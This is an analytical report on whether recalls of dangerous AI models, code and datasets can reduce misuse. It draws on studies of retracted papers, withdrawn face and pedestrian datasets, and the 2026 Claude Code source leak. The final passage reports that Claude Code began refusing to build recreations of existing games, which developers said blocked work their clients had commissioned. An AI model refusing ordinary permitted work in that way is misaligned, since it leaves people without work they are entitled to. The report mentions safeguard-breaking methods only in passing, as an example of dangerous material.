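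Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) compiled a dataset of more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from arXiv up to September 2024, along with the comments explaining why they were withdrawn. They sorted the reasons into ten categories, ranging from critical errors to policy violations.

Other preprint servers have different policies. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) allows biology preprints to be removed only in extraordinary circumstances. Under the *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*, SSRN, a server used heavily by economists and lawyers, can delete a paper's PDF and abstract when a journal retracts the corresponding article, leaving a notice that links to the journal's. This stops new readers from getting the paper there, but also prevents them from checking what was wrong with it.

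A preprint about AI and materials science shows how little an institution can do under arXiv's rules. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described an AI tool at a large American company that had supposedly helped researchers discover 44 percent more materials and file 39 percent more patents. The student also submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service had referred to the paper before any journal had published it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

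On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper. MIT understood that only authors could request withdrawal from arXiv, and it had directed the author to do so. The author had not, so MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Under arXiv's general rule, even a successful request would leave the November version readable.

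MIT therefore relied on publicity. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists acknowledged in a footnote to the preprint, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. They said they were speaking out because the paper was already influencing debate about AI's effect on science. Their statement was clearer than many retraction notices, but someone who had saved the PDF in December would learn of it only through the news, a colleague or a return visit to the preprint's page.

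### Why notices do not reach readers

Even when a publisher marks its own copy of a paper as retracted, copies on authors' websites and in university archives often stay unmarked. Shepperd and Yousefi found a median of three online versions of each retracted paper, and as many as 18. For 22 of the 120 papers, no available version was clearly labelled as retracted. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, said in a discussion at The Scholarly Kitchen that he had found retracted papers on laboratory websites and in researchers' personal libraries. One remedy is Crossmark, a logo in the PDF that links to the paper's current status, but readers have to think to click it.

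Readers who find a retraction notice may learn little about why the paper was retracted. In the Retraction Watch database, 56 percent of retracted computer science papers had little or no public explanation, compared with 26 percent in other fields. Among the AI articles in Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan's review, 38 percent had only generic or alternative reasons, such as "one or more" of several problems with peer review, citations and content. Readers of such a notice cannot tell whether the experiment was fraudulent or the editor was careless. Shepperd and Yousefi suspect that the vagueness is partly due to bulk retractions of conference papers, in which publishers may not examine each paper separately.

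Databases can also lose the information that a paper was retracted. One commenter at Retraction Watch downloaded the references of 47 retracted papers in bulk from Web of Science, a major citation index. The retraction appeared only in the article-type field, and the alert in EndNote, a reference manager, did not go off. Studd and colleagues added that some publishers had posted warnings on article pages that indexing services never picked up.

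Accurate database records do not by themselves stop researchers from citing retracted papers. Gracia found that OpenAlex, an open index of research, correctly flagged 392 of the 397 papers in the sample as retracted, yet more than half of the 397 still had later citations. The researchers who cited them either did not know of the retraction when they were writing or disregarded it.

Retracted papers also circulate without their notices in the data used to train language models. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training such models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 percent of those in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia did not test whether models repeat the papers' findings, so the study does not show that readers have been misled.

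### Trials and reforms

If people cite retracted papers mainly because they don't know about the retraction, telling them directly should help. DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre ran the largest test of this idea, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*. They randomly assigned 15,921 retracted papers to two groups. In January and February 2024, a program called RetractoBot emailed authors who had cited papers in one group but sent no emails about the other. Of these emails, 246,749 were deliverable. The researchers waited three months for papers already in press to appear, then counted new citations for a year.

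The emails had no detectable effect on the mean citation rate, with an estimated change of −0.007 (95 percent confidence interval from −0.055 to 0.041). Yet 80.6 percent of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question had been unaware of any of the retractions in question before the email. People who reply to such an email may not be typical, but lack of awareness was clearly common.

One possible explanation is that the emails went to people who had already cited the paper, while most new citations may come from others. In LaCroix's network model, the recipients should pass the retraction on because it is relevant to them. If they did, the effect on citations was too small to detect within a year. DeVito and colleagues suggest that reference managers that already flag retracted papers may have reduced the benefit of an email. Their trial is evidence against one-off messages to past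 citers, but it did not test warnings shown while an author prepares a reference list.

A smaller trial by Avenell and colleagues tested whether authors would correct work that depended on retracted research. It covered 88 systematic reviews, guidelines and similar publications that had cited retracted articles. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers: are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest?* (2023) reports that just over half of the authors replied when emailed. Of those, 80 percent were unsure how to proceed or did not intend to amend their papers. Some considered the publication too old, some had no time to repeat the analysis, and some thought removing one study would not change the result. A year later, one of the publications had been retracted and eight had warnings, only four of which were directly linked to the publication.

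Guillaume Cabanac's Feet of Clay Detector searches for articles that cite retracted work, and by 2024 Cabanac had posted public comments flagging more than 1,700 of these articles. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which some authors objected to such flags.

More recent reforms are meant to make the retraction notice appear wherever the paper's record does. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly publications, now distributes the Retraction Watch database, and the reference manager Zotero uses it to alert users to retracted papers. NISO, an American body that sets standards for publishers and libraries, has issued guidance on communicating retractions, which Studd and colleagues hope will improve the transfer of information to indexing services. No controlled trial has yet shown that any of these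 reforms reduces citations of retracted papers.

Some evidence suggests that clear labels help language models choose corrected text over the original. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from European Union laws, one as first published and one as officially corrected, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as original or corrected, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time, and the four larger models did so in at least 99 percent of cases. The labels were in the question itself, so the experiment does not show whether adding retraction notices to training data would work as well.

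## Whether evidence about false papers applies to dangerous ones

Researchers have measured the effect of retracting flawed papers far better than the effect of recalling dangerous AI work, so it is tempting to use the first to predict the second. Doing so relies on an argument by analogy:

1. Retraction reduces how often researchers cite a paper.
2. A recall of dangerous work resembles a retraction in the respects that make retraction effective.
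3. Whatever makes people stop citing a paper also makes them stop using dangerous work to do harm.
4. Therefore, a recall of dangerous work reduces its harmful use.

There is good evidence that retraction reduces citation. In large controlled studies, retracted papers lose around 60 percent of the citations they would otherwise have received. A paper retracted soon after publication can lose that share and still be cited more after retraction than before, because most of its citations would have come later. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that about 30 percent of the retracted papers that had any citations received more after retraction than before, which is compatible with a large loss. The other two premises have much weaker support.

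### What a notice tells its readers

A researcher who learns that a result is false has a selfish reason to stop using it, since work that relies on it will probably fail. Recalling material because it is dangerous gives no such reason to someone who wants to misuse it. The recall even suggests that the material works, because a method for breaking a model's safeguards, for example, is dangerous only if it works.

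Suppose that someone who wants to misuse such a method thinks it has a 30 percent chance of working. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance after reading a notice is

0.3 × a ÷ (0.3 × a + 0.7 × b)

where a is the probability of seeing the notice if the method works, and b the probability of seeing it if the method fails. A retraction for error is likelier if the method fails. If b is nine times a, the reader's estimate drops from 30 percent to about 5. A recall for danger is likelier if the method works, and if a is nine times b, the estimate rises to 79 percent. The figures are invented, but the two notices push the estimate in opposite directions whatever the exact numbers.

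This matters most for papers, because a reader may need weeks of programming to find out whether a method works. Someone who has a model's weights can try them out, so they have less to learn from the developer's opinion.

Recalling work because it is dangerous can therefore deter people only if they accept that they should not use it or fear being seen using it, since the recall cannot persuade them that the work is useless. Some retractions come close to testing whether either motive is enough, because the editors acted on ethical or legal grounds and did not dispute the findings.

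### Papers retracted for reasons other than error

In December 2021 the journal *Human Genetics* retracted a study of genetic variation among China's ethnic groups. According to The Intercept (2021), the editors doubted that the people who supplied the DNA had given informed consent. Yves Moreau, a professor of engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium, had spent two years pressing publishers to investigate such papers. Retraction Watch (2020) described an earlier case in which a journal retracted a study of Chinese minorities because its authors had not obtained the ethics approval they claimed. The Independent later reported mass retractions of similar studies at a Wiley journal, after campaigners argued that oppressed minorities may not have been free to refuse.

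In 2019 the bioethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues identified more than 400 papers on transplants in China that neither reported whether the donors had consented nor ruled out that the organs came from executed prisoners. By October 2025 journals had retracted only 44 of 445 such papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025).

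Some of these notices also raise doubts about the data. *Retraction* (2019), a notice in *PLOS ONE*, reports that most of the organs at the hospital had come from executed prisoners, and that the paper's authors had not documented ethics approval or answered questions about the availability of the underlying data. A reader might stop citing that paper out of distrust as well as disapproval. *Retraction* (2026), a notice in *Transplant International*, concerns the same hospital. The editors objected that nobody could verify where the organs came from, and that the journal does not accept data from the organs of executed prisoners.

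Nobody appears to have measured how these retractions affected later citations of the transplant papers or the genetic studies. This would be fairly easy to do for the transplant papers, because about 400 of them remain unretracted. Those 400 cover the same subject and drew the same public criticism in 2019, so they would make unusually good controls.

The closest available test covers a broader category, retracted articles. In *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact*, Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues (2016) matched each of 2,659 retracted articles with two control articles from the same journal and publication date whose earlier citations had followed a similar course. They divided each article's citations after the retraction year by its citations before. The median ratio was 0.5 for the retracted articles and 1.12 for the controls.

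They also read the notices for 1,666 of the articles and classified the reasons. One category, violation of rules, covers experiments on people without ethics approval, papers submitted without every co-author's agreement, and other breaches not directly related to an article's content. The estimated falls in the table compare each group's ratio with the ratio for all the controls, because Shuai and colleagues give no separate control figure for each reason.

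| Reason for retraction | Citations after ÷ citations before (median) | Approximate fall relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of rules | 0.50 | 55% |
| Error | 0.50 | 55% |
| Plagiarism or duplication | 0.50 | 55% |
| Falsification or fabrication | 0.33 | 71% |
| Misconduct covered by the media | 0.23 | 79% |

Papers retracted for breaking rules lost about as large a share of their citations as papers retracted for errors. If researchers stopped citing retracted papers only because they no longer believed the findings, those retracted for breaking rules should have kept more of their citations. This is the best evidence that a recall could work on researchers even if nobody says the findings are false.

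This evidence is still weak. The category mixes serious ethical breaches with disputes between co-authors, and none of the papers was necessarily dangerous. Many readers may also have seen only the word "retracted" and assumed that the results were wrong, especially since notices are often vague. A developer who openly recalls a model because it is dangerous would not benefit from that misunderstanding.

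Other figures suggest that researchers do treat retracted papers differently depending on the reason for retraction. *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews* (Brown, Bakker and Theis-Mahon, 2022) examined reviews that pool the results of many drug studies. Of 217 citations of papers retracted for ethical misconduct, such as plagiarism, faked peer review or authorship disputes, 117 (54 percent) came after the retraction, compared with 110 of 431 (26 percent) for papers with falsified or manipulated data. But the study had no matched controls, and journals usually detect plain plagiarism sooner than faked data. An earlier retraction leaves more time for citations after it, which could explain much of the difference.

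People outside research also distinguish between reasons for retraction when these are explained to them. In *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023), 44 participants considered whether different reasons would invalidate a paper's claim. Most thought fabrication would. They split on plagiarism, with 22 saying it would, 13 saying it would not and 9 unsure. One pointed out that a plagiarised claim could still be true. Similarly, a dangerous method could still work after its paper is retracted, and someone who wants to misuse it has every incentive to recognise this.

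### How much of the effect is disgrace

In Shuai and colleagues' figures, falsified papers lost more citations than erroneous ones. Azoulay and colleagues similarly found that fraud harmed related papers more than honest error did. A faked result is no more invalid than a mistaken one, so part of the loss probably comes from researchers avoiding a disgraced colleague.

That part of the effect may not carry over to AI recalls. A developer who withdraws a model because people are misusing it has usually not cheated anyone, and other researchers may admire the decision. They would then feel little shame in citing the model. Researchers could disapprove of the material itself, as they do of data from the organs of executed prisoners, but they would first have to agree that using it is wrong. That would be harder than agreeing that fraud is wrong, because AI researchers disagree about the dangers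 of open models.

Azoulay and colleagues found that retractions had no broad effect on a field when the retracted findings were still sound. This is good for science, because researchers don't abandon a promising subject when a valid study is retracted for, say, publishing data without permission. But it is discouraging for a recall of dangerous work, since researchers who continue along the same lines may soon publish a substitute.

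### Which users a notice can reach

Citation is unusually easy to police. Authors list every work they cite, reviewers and editors can check the list before publication, and anyone can object to it later. Authors can also drop a reference easily, because another paper can often support the same background point. Even so, notices fail to reach many people.

In *On the shoulders of fallen giants* (2024), Woo and Walsh examined 94,871 articles that cited 2,123 retracted papers. Citations made after the retraction were more likely to come from authors in distant fields, especially when the retracted paper had appeared in a prestigious journal. Woo and Walsh think that some authors rely on the journal's reputation when they cite work on unfamiliar subjects, perhaps without reading the paper. Outsiders depend on what they find by searching and don't hear about retractions from colleagues as specialists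 do.

Wikipedia's editors are also slow to react, although anyone can see and correct their work. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Nearly three quarters needed correcting, because they were added either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. The citations that needed correcting stayed in place for a median of 3.68 years. Corrections tended to come sooner when an automated program had flagged the reference. The reason for the retraction made no consistent difference on average, which fits with Shuai and colleagues' finding that papers retracted for rule violations lost as many citations as those retracted for errors. People who maintain a public record seem to respond to the retraction itself once they notice it.

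Journals do not always mark retracted articles clearly. *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns* follows 88 articles that lacked ethics approval. Almost two years after an official investigation, journals had published retraction notices for 79 of them, but had clearly and correctly marked the full text of only 48.

Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails does not have to cite it. Nobody reviews the emails before they are sent, and the victim is unlikely to learn which model the fraudster used. The fraudster may read a notice, but does not expect to lose a publication or a job by ignoring it, and has already decided to do something worse than disregard a developer's wishes. The third premise, that whatever reduces citation also reduces misuse, therefore fails for people who intend harm, at least where notices are concerned.

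### The case for small obstacles

One reply is that most people who would misuse AI are not determined experts. Many are unskilled, impatient or acting on impulse, and they use whatever is easiest to find. If a withdrawal forces them to search for a file, judge whether a copy is genuine and install it without instructions, some will give up. On this view, a little inconvenience is enough to prevent some misuse, so it hardly matters that these people ignore notices.

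The reply depends on a distinction between casual and determined users. A casual user will use dangerous material that appears among the first search results but will not work hard to find it. A determined user will spend days searching, pay for help or rebuild the material from a description. Determined users are not necessarily more skilled or more malicious than casual ones. A teenager who wants to make a humiliating fake image of a classmate may give up after ten minutes, while a curious hobbyist who intends no harm may persist for weeks.

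Inconvenience probably stops some people. Many commenters on Hugging Face cannot get a model to run even when the official page is available. Removing the page, its instructions and the place to ask for help would presumably stop more of them. If casual users cause most of the harm, a recall could prevent much of it.

But retraction studies provide almost no support for this view, because retraction doesn't make a paper harder to get, and some publishers even make it easier. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, studied 15 retracted articles from Elsevier journals that normally charge for access, and found that the publisher had made all of them free to read, with a stamp marking them as retracted. They suspect that this encourages people to use the articles, and recommend that publishers stop offering the full text. Free access to a false paper has some value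 because it lets readers see what was wrong, but free access to a dangerous paper would remove the paywall, the only obstacle that had kept some readers out.

The obstacles may also be temporary, because one skilled person can repackage a difficult tool so that unskilled people can use it as easily as before the recall. A withdrawal is therefore likely to hinder casual users most when the material is hard to run and nobody has yet made a convenient version. Withdrawing a popular model may add little inconvenience if simple copies are already circulating.

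### Whether a recall advertises the hazard

A public recall may also attract people who had never heard of the material. The most relevant study of retracted papers is Zheng, Fu and colleagues' *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025). They started with 15,461 articles that journals had retracted individually and picked out the 144 with at least four news mentions after retraction. They matched these with retracted articles that had no news mentions, by field, age, journal, author prominence and time from publication to retraction. Citations to the two groups had followed similar trends before retraction.

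Afterwards, yearly citations of the heavily covered papers rose, while those of the unmentioned papers did not change significantly. The estimate implies that citations of the covered papers nearly doubled relative to the others. Attention on blogs and on X had no statistically significant effect.

This does not mean that publicity cancels the effect of retraction. Zheng and colleagues compared retracted papers with other retracted papers, so they cannot say how many citations either group would have received without retraction. A paper retracted early might otherwise have gained far more. Zheng and colleagues also do not claim that the coverage caused the rise. Journalists may choose papers on subjects that scientists are about to discuss widely anyway.

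Shuai and colleagues found the opposite. Among the groups they compared, citations fell most for notorious misconduct cases that the media had covered, which involved 30 scientists and mostly concerned falsified data. Mistakes may have been more common among Zheng and colleagues' 144 papers. In a separately chosen group of articles that had drawn heavy news coverage before retraction, mistakes were a reason for retraction in 61 percent. People may well be more reluctant to cite a paper known for fraud than one known for a mistake. Neither study includes papers that became famous for being correct and dangerous.

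Some of the additional citations are also critical. Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine is the extreme case. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (Heibi and Peroni, 2020) found that citations of Wakefield's paper kept rising for 20 years, but that medical authors often condemned it strongly. Such citations may reduce the paper's influence.

In Bar-Ilan and Halevi's sample of retracted articles, 83 percent of 238 later citations treated the article as legitimate work and only 5 percent were negative. They chose articles that were still attracting many citations, so the sample shows how people cite such papers, not how many citations retraction prevents. Only one article received more negative citations than positive ones, a much-publicised study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues of rats fed genetically modified maize. Another journal republished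 that study in 2014, and 87 percent of the new version's 17 citations over the next two years were positive. Critics had mostly cited the retracted version, while supporters cited the new one.

Download counts for a recalled model would be similarly hard to interpret. Downloads might surge after the announcement, but the total would not show how many came from misusers and how many from journalists, safety researchers checking the danger or people saving a copy on principle. Unlike a critic who warns readers by citing a false paper, a critic who downloads a dangerous model does nothing to stop the next person from misusing it.

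Findings on online attention are less dramatic. According to Mohasel Arjomandi's summary, Peng, Romero and Horvát found in 2022 that retracted papers attract more attention online than comparable papers and that retraction does little to reduce it. Shi and colleagues, reviewing the same literature, add that the attention has often run out before the retraction, although a retraction can sometimes revive it. *Online Engagement with Retracted Articles* (2022) reports an average of 7.09 original tweets for retracted articles and 5.64 for others. The retracted articles may have been more striking to begin with, so the gap does not measure how much attention retraction creates.

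If most retractions pass unnoticed, they neither warn many people about a paper nor draw much attention to it. Recalls for danger may differ. In LaCroix and colleagues' network model, a correction spreads only among people who already believe the false finding. But news that a company has recalled a dangerous AI model interests people who had never heard of it, and they can learn from the news that the AI model exists and apparently works. The network model does not allow people to learn of a finding this way.

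Research on government censorship gives some idea of when removal increases demand. Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), studied China's block of Instagram in 2014. Millions of users got software to bypass the block, then joined Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. Chen and Yang, in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and found that access alone did not lead them to seek politically sensitive information. People apparently resist losing something they use every day but may show little interest in forbidden material they have never used.

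If the same is true of AI models, a recall would prompt the most searching when many people already rely on the model, and the least when few have heard of it. Neither study concerned dangerous material, and people who want their photographs back have a different motive from people seeking a weapon. Still, the studies suggest that an early, quiet withdrawal would attract less interest than a late, loud one. But a quiet withdrawal would lose most of its influence on law-abiding users, who can comply with a recall only if they know about it.

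### Researchers, companies and people who intend harm

The analogy holds best for AI researchers. They publish their methods, depend on reviewers and want to keep their reputations, so a clear notice could discourage them from using recalled work even if they believe it functions well. The similar losses for rule-breaking and erroneous papers support this, though the fall is unlikely to reach the full 60 percent. Part of that fall comes from disbelief and part from the disgrace of fraud, and a recall for danger may involve neither. Dropping a model from an experiment also takes more work than dropping a reference, and some researchers will have good reasons to keep using a recalled model, such as testing defences against it.

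The analogy is weaker for companies. In Azoulay and colleagues' study, industry researchers responded weakly to retractions, which suggests that scholarly disapproval matters less in industry. A company with a working product built on a recalled model would lose money by replacing it, and the recall gives it no reason to think the product will stop working. A contract, an insurer, a customer or a court may still lead it to comply. Those pressures could be stronger than any a journal can apply, but retraction studies do not measure them.

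Almost none of the evidence about retracting false papers applies to people who intend harm. Retraction warns researchers away from false results, but these people want to misuse material that works, and they have no scholarly reputation to protect. A recall can affect them only by making the material harder to get or run, which retraction does not attempt. Evidence about how recalls affect them therefore has to come from cases in which someone took the files down.

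## Datasets and code that stayed in use after withdrawal

In April 2019 the creators of two popular image datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, took them offline after critics objected to how the pictures were collected. Peng and colleagues later counted how often researchers kept using them. Their 2021 study is still the best measurement of what happens after someone withdraws AI material, though it covers only published research.

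### Two withdrawn datasets of people

DukeMTMC is a 2016 dataset of video footage from Duke University's campus, designed for testing programs that follow many people from one camera to the next. Microsoft researchers introduced MS-Celeb-1M, a face recognition dataset of about 10 million images, the same year. Many of its "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people, and nobody had asked for their consent. An investigation by the researchers Harvey and Laplace and reporting in the *Financial Times* revealed that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets in research.

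To see whether the datasets stayed in use, Peng and colleagues used an academic search engine to list papers that cited either dataset or one of its better-known derivatives, and found about 1,400 for each. They sampled a fifth of each list, spread across the years, and one of them read every sampled paper to see whether its authors had used the data. This measures use more directly than counting citations. With a further sample for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face dataset that its creators never withdrew, they covered 946 papers.

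The table shows the uses they found in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals.

| What the paper used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative datasets | 72 | 17 |
| Models trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total in the 20% sample | 73 | 54 |
| Total multiplied by five | 365 | 270 |

Multiplying by five assumes that the sampled papers were typical of the rest. With samples of this size, chance alone could put the true totals between roughly 290 and 440 for DukeMTMC and between 205 and 335 for MS-Celeb-1M. The true totals are probably higher than the estimates, because the lists left out papers that cited only obscure derivatives, and because Peng and colleagues compiled the lists in December 2020, before the search engine had added all of that year's papers. A paper that used two derivatives may count twice, so these are numbers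 of uses, not of papers.

The study has no control group, so it cannot be used to estimate E, the proportion of use that a recall prevents. E is 0 if researchers would have used DukeMTMC 365 times in 2020 without the withdrawal, and 0.5 if they would have used it 730 times. Labeled Faces in the Wild would be a poor control because it dates from 2007 and its use was at a different stage. A better control would be a pedestrian dataset from about 2016 that had been about as popular as DukeMTMC and stayed online.

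Some of the 2020 papers may also describe research that began before April 2019. A count for 2022 would have helped to separate these from papers by people who ignored the withdrawal or never heard of it. The study still shows that the withdrawal was far from completely effective in its first full year.

### How derivatives kept the data in use

DukeMTMC-ReID, the cropped set of images for recognising the same person in different pictures, accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC and was still freely available. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers note that critics object to this kind of recognition because of its uses in surveillance. The withdrawal therefore left up the most popular and arguably most troubling version. The researchers call the removal "only a cosmetic response" to the ethical concerns.

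The licences made little difference to whether the datasets kept circulating. DukeMTMC's licence allowed anyone to share and adapt the data for non-commercial purposes, which covered the derivatives people offered. MS-Celeb-1M's licence prohibited passing on the dataset or anything made from it, but copies and derivatives still circulated.

MS-Celeb-1M most commonly stayed in use through models trained on it. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that had released face recognition models trained on the dataset, and 20 of them were still available. A trained model has already learned from the photographs how to tell faces apart, so someone can run it or adapt it to a related task without the photographs, and deleting them does not change it. Only 3 of the 21 repositories repeated the dataset's restriction to non-commercial research, while 18 had licences that allowed commercial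 use.

Whether this matters depends on the objection to the dataset. A trained model mostly avoids the problem of strangers looking through people's photographs, but it raises a greater surveillance concern than the photographs do because it can already recognise faces.

The withdrawals may still have reduced use of the original files. In the sample, the original MS-Celeb-1M accounted for about half of the uses up to the end of 2019 but a fifth in 2020. The original DukeMTMC fell from about 12 percent to 1 percent. The missing pages may have pushed researchers towards derivatives, but the derivatives were also newer and often more convenient, so researchers might have switched to them anyway.

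### Withdrawal without an explanation

Peng and colleagues think the withdrawals also had little influence because the creators never told people to stop using the data. The DukeMTMC page simply stopped working. One of its creators apologised in Duke's student newspaper that June, saying that the team had broken the university's research ethics guidelines by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. Someone looking for the dataset would probably not have seen the apology. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had taken down MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over".

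A researcher who found a dead link could reasonably have blamed a technical fault or routine site maintenance. Taking the pages down also removed the official copies of the licences, including the one that prohibited redistributing MS-Celeb-1M.

Lack of information probably doesn't fully explain the continued use. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people looking for the withdrawn datasets, and two of them mentioned the privacy investigations but asked for the data anyway. Another came from a student writing a thesis who had found that all the papers on the subject used DukeMTMC. Researchers use datasets like this as benchmarks, testing their programs on the same data to compare results. A researcher who gives up a benchmark loses the comparison with earlier work, even if other data would work equally well for building the program.

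The withdrawal of Tiny Images, a dataset criticized for its offensive labels, came with clearer instructions. The dataset's creators asked people to stop using it and to delete any copies they had downloaded. Peng and colleagues did not measure whether this worked better. The clear request probably helped at least a little, but the RetractoBot trial, in which emails about retractions had no detectable effect on citations, is a reason not to expect too much.

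### Unreliable medical data on Kaggle

Journals can put more pressure on researchers by retracting papers that rely on a bad dataset. They recently retracted papers that used medical datasets from Kaggle, a Google-owned site where users upload data for machine learning. The problems were poor quality, missing consent and copyright. None of these datasets was hazardous in the way a cyberattack program is.

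One withdrawn dataset contained more than 2,900 photographs of children, which a retired engineer had downloaded from websites about autism and labelled as autistic or not. By May 2022 Kaggle had removed it for breaking the site's terms of service. The engineer put the files on another site, and two other users posted apparent copies on Kaggle. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reported that the publisher planned to retract 38 publications that had used some version of the dataset, and found at least 90 that cited one. Some of these publications may predate the takedown. The original takedown removed only one upload, and the copies on Kaggle stayed up until The Transmitter asked Google about them.

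In 2026 the statistician Adrian Barnett complained to Kaggle about a set of images that supposedly showed stroke patients. Many showed people with Bell's palsy, a different condition, and others showed film stars, including Sylvester Stallone as Rambo. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Kaggle did not act on the complaint about quality. Barnett then traced four of the photographs to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and by July Kaggle had removed the dataset. Visitors now find an error page with no explanation, as they did with DukeMTMC, though Kaggle does send its reasons to the uploader.

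*Scientific Reports* had already retracted a paper that used these images to train a program for detecting strokes. Even so, researchers kept using the dataset, including in at least two papers published in 2026. It is too early to tell whether the removal will reduce the dataset's use, since papers take months to appear.

Barnett and a doctoral student, Alexander Gibson, had earlier examined two tables of supposed patient records, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reported in May that they had found 124 papers with models built on these tables. *Scientific Reports* had retracted three of the papers. Eighty-six review articles cited the papers. At least two of the models had public websites, and retracting a paper does not shut down its model's website.

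Kaggle said that neither table broke its terms, and the stroke table was still online in July, so its continued use is evidence about warnings and retractions, not about withdrawal. One author defended using it by citing 25 other papers that had done so. In July, Retraction Watch reported, a new preprint justified using the table on the grounds that it had appeared in more than 100 articles. That figure came from Barnett's work criticising the table.

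This is discouraging for recalls that rely on persuasion, because these researchers used the table even though a model trained on fake patient records is unlikely to work on patients. However, Springer Nature's audit shows that a publisher can find and penalize many of the researchers who used a dataset.

### The Claude Code leak

Code is also hard to recall because someone can write a new program that does the same job. The clearest example began on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Users normally received only a finished version to run, but that day's update included a file of about 60 megabytes from which anyone could reconstruct the original source code, about 512,000 lines (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*).

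The leak exposed the harness, the software around a model that tells it how to use other tools and limits what it does (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). It did not include the weights of Anthropic's models. An early version of the code had leaked in the same way in February 2025, and Anthropic had taken it down. This time people copied the code to GitHub and began analysing it within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

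Anthropic responded with a copyright notice to GitHub, where users can "fork" a repository to make a personal copy that stays linked to the original. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), GitHub disabled the whole network of more than 8,100 linked repositories because it exceeded 100 repositories and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed its copyright as much as the original did. Many of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository for Claude Code. Within hours, the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, which allowed GitHub to restore the others.

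The final request covered only 97 of the disabled repositories, about 1 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* misread the larger number as a count of copies and adaptations of the leaked code. The smaller number doesn't measure how far the code had spread either, because it leaves out private copies and those on other sites.

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, anticipated legal action and used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in a different programming language, Python. The new repository gained 100,000 bookmarks and, by Jenkins' account, grew faster than any other in GitHub's history. It was still online a month later. Its developers say it contains none of Anthropic's code, and no court has decided whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright.

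Bookmarks reflect interest in the rewrite, but they don't measure how many people ran it or how well it worked. Jin had rewritten the core design, which was far less than the full half a million lines. Even so, people could learn a good deal about how Claude Code worked from the new version without opening any leaked files.

The leaked code also remained in use, and at least one group of researchers openly analysed it more than three months after the takedown. In July, *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven programming assistants, including Claude Code "via a circulated source snapshot". It notes that a similar study by Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published the source.

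### When AI can rebuild a program

Programmers have long been able to write a new program that does what an old one does. Firms have sometimes had one group study the original and another write the replacement, to avoid copying protected code. Rewriting a program used to take a team and a good deal of time. Now one person can direct an AI assistant that does much of the writing, starting from the old code or a description of its design.

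A recall of code has to cover rewrites as well as copies. A hosting platform can search for files that are identical to the original or share long passages with it, but a rewrite in another programming language may share almost no text with it. To find rewrites, the platform would have to judge what each program does, which is harder and more likely to wrongly flag other programs. GitHub disabled thousands of unrelated repositories even when it was looking only for copies.

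The same ability weakens a recall that removes the code but leaves the paper up, because such a recall works only if readers can't write the program themselves. If an assistant can write a working version from the paper in an evening, the paper is nearly as useful as the code. Whether it can depends on how much the paper reveals, since a short summary may leave out the details that make the method work.

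Rewriting helps much less with datasets and weights. Nobody can reconstruct photographs of particular people on Duke's campus from a description of the dataset, and rewriting a training program does not recover the weights that the original training produced.

Companies that run hosted assistants can refuse some of this work. In late October 2026, users reported a new instruction in Claude Code against building "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under another name (Parreno, 2026, *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*). Developers complained that the rule also blocked work their clients had commissioned (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*). A similar rule could cover recalled hazardous programs, and fewer people would have a legitimate reason to object. But it would not restrict anyone who used another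 company's assistant or ran an open-weight model on their own computer.
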